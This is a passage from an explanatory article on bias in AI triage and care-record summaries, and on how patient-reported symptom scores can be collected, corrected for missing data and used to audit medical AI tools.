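| Psychiatric history | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

Young and Matthews, who summarise the same study, add homelessness, age and substance use to the list of details that caused harm. The table gives maximums, so the typical effect was smaller. But even if it occurred in only a few per cent of cases, an emergency department that sees hundreds of patients a day would encounter it regularly.

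Stigmatizing versions of a detail also did more harm than neutral versions every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but the published examples change the facts as well as the wording. One pair compares "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", a count that contains no judgement. Another compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Those are different medical situations, and any doctor would want to know which applied.

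Using real outcomes is a major strength, but it creates a problem because the researchers added the details themselves, and those details may not have been true of the patients. Suppose frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other people who look equally ill. A model that moved them down the queue would then be right more often than wrong in a real waiting room. The experiment would still record only harm, because the researchers attached the label to patients they already knew had got worse. To settle this, they would need to compare patients who really were frequent visitors with patients who weren't.

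Random variation is a less likely explanation, since adding a patient's race or insurance status had no consistent effect. Still, almost any extra sentence can change some decisions. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), adding a history of substance use changed 26.4% of one model's triage decisions, 19.9% towards less urgent care and 6.5% towards more urgent care. But a statement that the patient did *not* use drugs also changed 13.1% of that model's decisions, again mostly towards less urgent care. For another model, a history of substance use changed only 7.7% of decisions, mostly towards more urgent care.

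*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong triage level to about a third of the most urgent cases. A model that is sometimes misled by a psychiatric history could therefore still be an improvement on human triage. But nurses can also see that a patient is sweating and grey, whereas these models had only the text.

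### Summaries that soften

A model can also weaken an account that nobody doubted, just by summarising it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people who received care from a London council. He made a second version of each description with the person's gender swapped, and checked that the two versions otherwise matched. Four models then summarised both versions. Two were from 2024 (Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3) and two were from 2019.

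Llama 3's summaries of men and women were alike on every measure, but Gemma's differed. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391), and about 8% more related to mental health. They described men's medical histories or needs as "complex" more often than women's (167 times against 105), and more often described women as coping "despite" their problems (753 times against 478).

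Some summaries of the same record differed depending on whether the patient was a man or a woman. One said that a man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". Summaries of another record, which described mobility and memory problems, called the man "unable to access the community" and the woman "able to manage her daily activities".

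Gemma produced these differences mostly by leaving things out of the women's summaries or describing them vaguely, and rarely by making up illnesses. Across all four models and tens of thousands of summaries, Rickman found only 18 medical terms that weren't in the original record. A care manager who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Rickman measured the models' wording rather than care decisions, so the study doesn't show that any woman would have received less care. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and are now old. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 is probably the more lasting result. Two models of similar size from the same year produced very different results, and a council that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

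### When patients describe their own symptoms

A model chatting with a patient has no clinician's note to follow, but the way the patient writes can still change its advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) set out a way to test this by having a model rewrite patients' messages to sound more unsure or more expressive. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used the same kinds of rewrites to compare five models with ten physicians. The physicians and models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. The researchers counted the majority view of three physicians on the original case as correct.

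The rewrites were mild. A model made messages more expressive by adding words like "really" and "very", so one patient's "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". It made messages uncertain by adding "I think" or "maybe".

On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. With expressive wording, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5's fell by 15.9. These drops may be exaggerated, because the original cases included many exam-style questions, while the researchers changed the tone of only the patients' messages.

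A stricter analysis compared the same cases before and after rewriting, and kept only those in which most physicians gave the same answer both times. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across changes of tone and gender, and Qwen2.5's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, partly because the analysis excluded cases on which they had changed their answers.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did, and rewriting a message often made them do so even more often. This is evidence against a general habit of playing down what patients say. By contrast, models chose less treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. Perhaps models follow the tone of the text, recommending more care when a patient writes emphatically and less when a clinician writes sceptically. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different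 models and questions.

Patients' dialect could matter too. Young and Matthews cite research from outside medicine in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. A patient who types her own symptoms reveals a dialect that a clinician's note would usually hide.

The clearest evidence that patients' phrasing can lead to underestimation comes from ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched publicly in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test using 60 clinician-written cases, each presented in 16 ways. When a case included remarks that minimised the symptoms, the advice shifted towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

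ChatGPT Health also recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of impending respiratory failure and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Basu (2026) makes a similar complaint about triage systems in general in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*. He writes that they can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off".

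The same model can send too many people to the doctor and too few to the emergency room. It may recommend an appointment both to someone with a harmless ache, who doesn't need one, and to someone whose breathing is starting to fail, who needs an ambulance. The second patient is at particular risk if, like many people, she thinks she should tough it out. If she writes that it's probably nothing, a model that believes her will underrate her illness even though no clinician has doubted her.

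## How should patients' reports be collected to train and test AI?

A patient who tells a chatbot that her breathlessness is probably nothing may get dangerously reassuring advice. If a questionnaire asks how bad her breathlessness was at its worst, she has to choose an answer, which developers can use to train or test a model. But patients' answers contain errors too, and a model will learn those as readily as clinicians' errors.

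### From questions to a score

The designers of a questionnaire decide which symptoms to ask about, what period patients should recall, which answers to offer and how to score them. The National Cancer Institute made these choices for PRO-CTCAE, the patient version of its side-effect grades. Here are its three questions on general pain, slightly shortened, with the score for each answer.

| In the last 7 days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
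|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often did you have pain? | Never | Rarely | Occasionally | Frequently | Almost constantly |
| How severe was it at its worst? | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |
| How much did it interfere with your activities? | Not at all | A little bit | Somewhat | Quite a bit | Very much |

Suppose one patient has rare but very severe attacks (1, 4, 1) and another has a mild ache almost all the time (4, 1, 1). Both sets of answers add up to 6, so a model trained on the total wouldn't distinguish between the two patients, though a doctor probably would. There is no standard rule for combining the answers, so developers would do better to use them as three separate labels.

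The form covers some symptoms in less detail than others. Patients report how often they had nausea and how severe it was, but only whether they had a rash. A model trained on these answers couldn't learn how severe a rash was, as it could with nausea. Researchers also ask only about the symptoms they expect a treatment to cause, so the answers don't cover any others.

Because the questions cover a whole week, a patient who had very severe pain on Monday night should answer "very severe" even if Friday's note correctly describes her as comfortable. A model that rated her pain as mild from that note would seem to underrate it. *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period* describes a version that asks about the past day, which would suit a single day's note better.

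Electronic forms can also skip questions that don't apply. Someone who never had pain doesn't need to rate its severity, and the researchers who used the 24-hour version scored these skipped questions as 0. But if a database also stores a 0 when a patient was too ill to finish the form, a model will learn that some of the sickest patients had no pain.

PROMIS, a set of questionnaires developed with US government funding since 2004, lets researchers compare patients who answered different questions. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how "difficult" each question is. *Daily functioning and (health-related) quality of life of young adult survivors* gives the example of a question about getting out of bed, which is easy for most people, and one about running five miles, which is hard. A "yes" to the question about running is therefore evidence of much better physical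 functioning.

For a yes-or-no question, a common form of the model is:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the person's level of functioning, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates people whose functioning is above b from people below it. Suppose a is 2 for both questions, and b is −3 for getting out of bed and 1.5 for running five miles. A person with average functioning (θ = 0) then has a 99.8% chance of answering "yes" about getting out of bed and a 5% chance about running.

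Once researchers have estimated a and b for many questions, a computer can use anyone's answers to find the most plausible θ. Most PROMIS questions offer five answers, which requires a longer version of the formula. PROMIS then reports a T-score, on which 50 is the average of a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation.

PROMIS has a bank of 40 questions on pain interference, meaning how far pain limits someone's life. A clinic can use a fixed set of eight or let a computer choose each question based on the previous answers. *Defining chronic pain impact levels* used both methods and could compare the results, because both give T-scores centred on the US population. A developer could therefore pool scores from clinics that used different questions. But these scores can't replace a 0–10 pain rating, since a person in severe pain may still go to work.

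### When the sickest patients leave the form blank

Nielsen, Mercieca-Bebber and colleagues followed 681 people in Denmark with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, for up to two years (*Relationship between reasons for intermittent missing patient-reported outcomes data and missing data*, 2024). If a patient had not answered a questionnaire within a week, a nurse asked why and invited them to complete it late. Patients eventually completed 96% of the 7,534 follow-up questionnaires.

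The nurses recovered 91% of the questionnaires that patients had forgotten or overlooked, but only 40% of those that patients had missed because they were in hospital or were physically or mentally unable to answer. These sicker patients' late answers were clearly worse than their previous answers on 10 of 22 measures. On scales from 0 to 100, their appetite loss rose from 19 to 36 and their physical functioning fell from 68 to 57. Their pain rose from 33 to 38, which could have been chance. Patients who had forgotten the form were no worse than before.

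The sick patients who never answered may have been even worse off than those who answered late. The last time they answered on time, they had reported worse health than the late responders on four measures.

Other studies disagree about who leaves forms blank. In *Symptoms, Symptom Profiles, and Healthcare Utilization in Patients with Hematologic Malignancies*, patients with blood cancers who completed questionnaires were less likely to have died than those who didn't, and rural patients completed fewer. But *The association of diabetes mellitus and routinely collected patient‐reported outcomes* found that cancer patients who never responded were more likely to have early-stage disease. *Fatigue, depression, and impaired health-related quality of life*, a study of rare liver diseases, similarly found that people who responded had poorer liver function than those who didn't. Perhaps people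 with mild disease see less reason to fill in a form. Because the findings conflict, a hospital has to find out who is missing from its own data.

An invented example shows what happens to a model if the sickest patients are missing. Groups A and B each have 100 patients, 60 with a pain of 4 and 40 with a pain of 8. A patient's group is the only information in their record that helps the model tell patients apart.

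| | Patients with a pain of 4 | Patients with a pain of 8 | Average pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in either group | 60 | 40 | 5.6 |
| Group A, completed forms | 54 | 20 | 5.1 |
| Group B, completed forms | 54 | 10 | 4.6 |

A model trained on the completed forms will predict 5.1 for group A and 4.6 for group B. It will underrate both groups, and group B by about twice as much, even though every label is an honest self-report. If developers test it on completed forms from similar patients, its average error will be zero. In the Massachusetts primary care data, Black patients did leave the questionnaire blank more often than white patients, though nobody knows whether the sickest patients were the most likely to leave it blank.

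Following up on blank forms helps, especially if staff record why each one was blank. Suppose that in group A, the 6 missing patients with a pain of 4 had forgotten the form and the 20 with a pain of 8 were too ill. Nurses then get answers from 5 of the 6 and 8 of the 20, close to the Danish rates. The average rises only to 5.3, because most of the ill patients are still missing. But because staff recorded the reasons, developers can count each of the 8 ill patients' answers 2.5 times, to represent all 20, and each of the 5 forgetful patients' answers 1.2 times, to represent all 6. This brings the average back to 5.6. The correction works only if the ill patients who answer late resemble those who never answer, and the Danish results suggest that the corrected average would still be somewhat too low.

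### When the same answer means something different

Even if every patient answers, the same score may mean different things in different groups. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether people from different groups who have the same overall score answer a particular question differently. Stephen Cole, Ichiro Kawachi and colleagues (2000) did this in *Test of item-response bias in the CES-D scale*, using older New Haven residents' answers to a depression questionnaire. Among people with similar overall symptoms, Black people had more than twice the odds of white people of giving a higher answer to the question about others being unfriendly, and nearly three times the odds on the question about feeling disliked.

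When Black patients answered the two questions, they may have been describing how others treated them rather than a symptom of depression. A model trained on the total score would then overrate depression in some of them. Dropping the two questions would be a simple fix, but only someone who had run the test would know to do it.

Translation creates a similar problem. The National Cancer Institute has checked the wording of PRO-CTCAE in more than 60 languages, but even in a clear and natural translation, the word for "severe" can mean a different amount of pain. PROMIS has the same problem. *Measuring PROMIS pain interference in German patients with chronic conditions* explains that researchers estimated the properties of the original pain questions from Americans' answers. If people agree more readily with a translated question, scoring their answers with the American values will make their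 pain seem worse than it is.

Comparing groups' average scores can't show whether a questionnaire works equally well for them. In *Characterization of Clinical Symptoms by Race Among Women*, white women reported more distress than Black women in similar circumstances. But *Patient‐reported symptom burden in routine oncology care* (Bulls, Chang and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for overall symptoms in 5,798 patients at a Florida cancer centre. Among patients with symptoms, Black patients' scores were 11% higher than white patients' after adjustment.

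The results may differ because Bulls and colleagues didn't adjust for income, which accounted for much of the extra burden that the study of women would have predicted for Black patients. They also used each patient's worst score across all visits, so patients who came more often had more chances to record a high score.

Some patients also change their answers because they worry about losing treatment or being disbelieved, as the interviews with chemotherapy staff and sickle cell patients suggested. A questionnaire won't remove either worry if the oncologist who sets the next dose will read the answers. Researchers could measure the effect by telling a randomly chosen group of patients that only the research team will see their answers, then comparing their scores with other patients' scores.

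Money may also affect what patients report. In *Association Between Compensation Status and Outcome After Surgery* (2005), Harris, Mulford and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that patients involved in compensation claims had 3.8 times the odds of an unsatisfactory result. Some may have exaggerated, but they may also have had worse injuries or more physically demanding jobs, and a long dispute with an insurer could make anyone feel worse. The difference is a good reason to label answers from compensation claims when combining them with answers from ordinary care.

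Using a model can also change how patients answer. If patients learn that a score of 7 gets them a faster appointment, some who would have said 6 will say 7. Developers who trained the model on answers from a research study, where scores didn't affect care, would need to retest it once hospitals start using it. The standards patients use to rate their symptoms can also shift during a long illness (response shift), so a change in score over two years is harder to interpret than a change over two days.

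### Would believing patients lead to more opioids?

American hospitals have already tried paying more attention to patients' pain scores, and critics say this helped cause the opioid epidemic. In the mid-1990s, the American Pain Society began promoting pain as the "fifth vital sign", which staff should check as routinely as pulse or temperature. The Veterans Health Administration adopted the idea in 1999. In 2001, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to assess pain. Opioid prescribing rose steeply over the same period.

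The timing fits the critics' argument, but we can't tell from it how much of the rise in prescribing was due to pain scores. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996 and misled doctors about how addictive it was. Many pain specialists were also telling doctors that opioids were safe for long-term use. If the marketing worked, it would also have increased prescribing.

*Measuring Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Does Not Improve Quality of Pain Management* (Mularski, White-Chu and colleagues, 2006) compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic before it introduced routine pain scores with 300 visits afterwards. Doctors prescribed a new painkiller at 8.7% of visits before the change and 11.0% after it, a difference that could have been due to chance. About half of the patients who reported substantial pain got no new treatment at that visit.

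A cancer hospital in Florida went further and tied treatment to the score. Vila, Smith and colleagues (2005) studied the results in *The Efficacy and Safety of Pain Management Before and After Implementation of Hospital-Wide Pain Management Standards*. Patients became slightly more satisfied with their pain care, but cases of dangerous oversedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 days in hospital. These cases were still rare, and staff may have become better at reporting them, but the increase is a serious warning against letting the score determine the dose.

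The objection is a good argument against automatic prescribing, but a much weaker one against believing patients. A doctor can accept that someone's pain is an 8 and still think an opioid is the wrong treatment. In *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (2018), Krebs, Gravely and colleagues randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic back, hip or knee pain to treatment with or without opioids. By the patients' own reports, the two groups functioned about equally well after a year, and the opioid group had slightly more pain (4.0 out of 10, compared with 3.5).

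Developers should keep a model's estimate of pain separate from its advice on treatment, and train the two on different labels. They can train the estimate on patients' self-reports, but should base the advice on evidence about which treatments help and what harm they do. If a model lowers its pain estimate because an opioid would be risky, a physiotherapist or surgeon who reads the estimate won't know how much the patient is suffering. Even with separate outputs, some busy doctors may prescribe a strong drug when they see a pain score of 9, so a hospital that introduces such a model should monitor prescriptions and oversedation.

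### Does asking patients improve their care?

Filling in questionnaires takes effort, and patients are often exhausted, so it matters whether they benefit from doing it. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Cancer Care* (Balitsky, Rayner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 randomised trials in which clinicians received patients' questionnaire results during cancer treatment. Patients in the questionnaire groups died at a lower rate (hazard ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), but that figure comes from only three trials with 1,289 patients, and one of those trials supplied 76% of the weight.

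The questionnaire groups had slightly better quality of life after 12 weeks, by 2.45 points on a 100-point scale, but showed no clear difference after 24 or 48 weeks. They also had fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions, but chance could explain both differences.

A larger trial has since weakened the evidence that reporting symptoms helps patients live longer. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) assigned 52 American cancer practices to weekly symptom surveys or usual care. The surveys alerted the care team to severe or worsening symptoms. Among 1,191 patients with metastatic cancer, survival was about the same in both groups (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.83 to 1.17). A rough calculation that combines this trial with the three earlier ones gives a hazard ratio of about 0.90 (interval 0.81 to 1.01).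 Patients may live a little longer if clinicians see their reports, but the trials no longer show this clearly.

The surveys did have other benefits. Patients who completed them averaged 1.02 emergency visits in a year, compared with 1.30 under usual care. Their physical functioning also took longer to decline (a median of 12.6 months, compared with 8.5). They completed 91.5% of the weekly surveys, so even people with advanced cancer will answer regularly if someone acts on the answers.

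*Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, August 2026) reports a German trial of 909 women. After six months, women whose answers could trigger a call from a nurse or doctor scored 5.4 points better on fatigue than women in the group without alerts. A difference of 3.3 points matters to patients. But the women in the alert group had already reported less fatigue at the start, when some may have known which group they were in. The researchers adjusted for that difference, but adjustment can't remove every effect of knowing the group. More women in the group without alerts left the questionnaires blank, and women in poorer condition were more likely to drop out.

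About half of the calls that followed an alert led to no further action. Those calls may have wasted the nurses' time or reassured the women, but the trial wasn't designed to find out which. None of these trials tested questionnaires that nobody reads, so they don't show that collecting scores only to train a model would help the patients who provide them.

Questionnaires can also bring medical records closer to what patients report. *Impact of adoption of patient-reported outcomes in clinical practice on the accuracy* (Marino, Baratelli and colleagues, 2020) compares cancer patients treated at a Turin hospital in 2017, before the clinic introduced a symptom form, with patients treated in 2018, when doctors could read the completed form before each visit. Patients in both years also filled in a separate questionnaire, which the researchers checked against doctors' records of 412 visits.

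| Symptom the patient reported | Missing from the record without the form | Missing from the record with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 59.6% | 42.3% |
| Pain, "quite a bit" or "very much" | 41.2% | 29.4% |
| Diarrhoea | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Constipation | 92.1% | 69.6% |
| Fatigue | 82.1% | 64.1% |

The form probably helped, because the same doctors and nurses treated similar patients a few months apart. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so something else could have changed between the two years. Even with the form, doctors left out pain at four in ten of the visits where patients reported it, though they had not been told to copy it down. The study counted any mention of pain as a match, so it can't show whether doctors recorded the right severity. A hospital that wants self-reports for training should save patients' answers directly, as Marino and colleagues also suggest, rather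 than rely on doctors to include them in the notes.

### What trial standards and regulators require

Researchers who test AI in clinical trials are expected to follow two checklists from 2020, SPIRIT-AI for the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI for its results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains them using the example of a trial of software that reads knee X-rays. The researchers would have to name the software version, explain how they obtained and selected the X-rays, and state which patients and images they accepted, because a tool that works on perfect images may fail on ordinary ones. But neither checklist requires researchers to ask patients how much their knees hurt.

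Another checklist, CONSORT-PRO, applies to trials that use patients' reports. Researchers who follow it give evidence that the questionnaire is sound and explain how they handled missing answers. Karsten and colleagues followed it, which is partly why we know so much about their trial's weaknesses. A trial that measures an AI tool's effect on patients' pain should follow both CONSORT-AI and CONSORT-PRO. But these are standards for reporting trials honestly, and a company can sell a tool without running such a trial.

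Regulators leave a similar gap. The FDA's guidance explains how to choose and justify a patient-reported outcome, but the agency has no general rule requiring AI developers to use one. The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to examine their training data for biases that could affect people's health. Clinicians' underestimation of pain seems to be such a bias, but the Act doesn't require developers to look for it by comparing labels with patients' own scores. A model that exactly reproduces clinicians' pain ratings, including their underestimates, could therefore probably satisfy both regulators.

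### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can check a tool itself before relying on it, and some hospitals already collect the data they would need. *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy* describes a system at six American cancer centres that stores patients' symptom reports in the same electronic record as their clinical notes.

Suppose an AI tool reads clinicians' notes and rates pain from 0 to 10. For several weeks, staff would ask every patient for a score on the same scale, covering the same period as the note. Clinicians would see the score only after finishing the note, so it couldn't influence what they wrote, but they could still act on severe pain. If a patient didn't answer, staff would record why and try again later.

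The hospital would then subtract each patient's score from the tool's rating to get the signed error. If the tool gives a 6 to someone who reported a 9, the error is −3. Without the minus sign, a rating that is 3 points too low would look the same as one that is 3 points too high.

Staff should compare patients by group and severity together. In this invented example, the tool treats patients in the two groups identically if they report the same pain.

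| | Error for patients who report a 3 | Error for patients who report an 8 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (half report an 8) | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Group B (three quarters report an 8) | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The tool's average error is more negative for group B only because more of its patients are in severe pain, which the tool underrates in both groups. If the tool were biased against group B, its error would be more negative for group B than for other patients with the same score. The underrating of severe pain still harms group B more often.

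Some of that underrating would be regression to the mean, because notes leave out much of what patients feel. Staff could check whether the tool has also learned to discount patients' reports by running it again with the patient's score added to the note. If the note includes "reports pain of 8" and the tool still estimates 6.5, it is discounting the patient's report. Comparing the tool's ratings with clinicians' own ratings of the same patients would show whether it does better or worse than they do.

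The test needs many patients. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a test with 100 patients in each group would measure the difference between the groups to within about 0.7 points, and one with 400 in each group would measure it to within about 0.35. Each level of severity needs groups of this size, so a small hospital might have to pool its results with others.

Next, staff would reword some real notes without changing the facts. They could change "reports pain of 8" to "insists pain is 8" and run each version several times, including the original, to measure how much ratings vary by chance. If ratings are consistently lower with "insists", the clinician's doubt is affecting them. Staff could also change only the score, from 5 to 8. If the tool's rating rises by three points, it is giving the patient's number full weight, and a rise of one and a half points means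 half weight. Staff should also record the tool's advice on treatment and urgency in every run, because the advice can change even when the rating doesn't.

The AI would need a separate test for patients who can't answer for themselves. Staff or relatives could rate these patients' pain, but the hospital should mark those scores as observer ratings and keep them out of the main comparison. The hospital should also publish how many patients never answered and why, since a tool that works well for everyone who completed the form could still fail those too ill to complete it.
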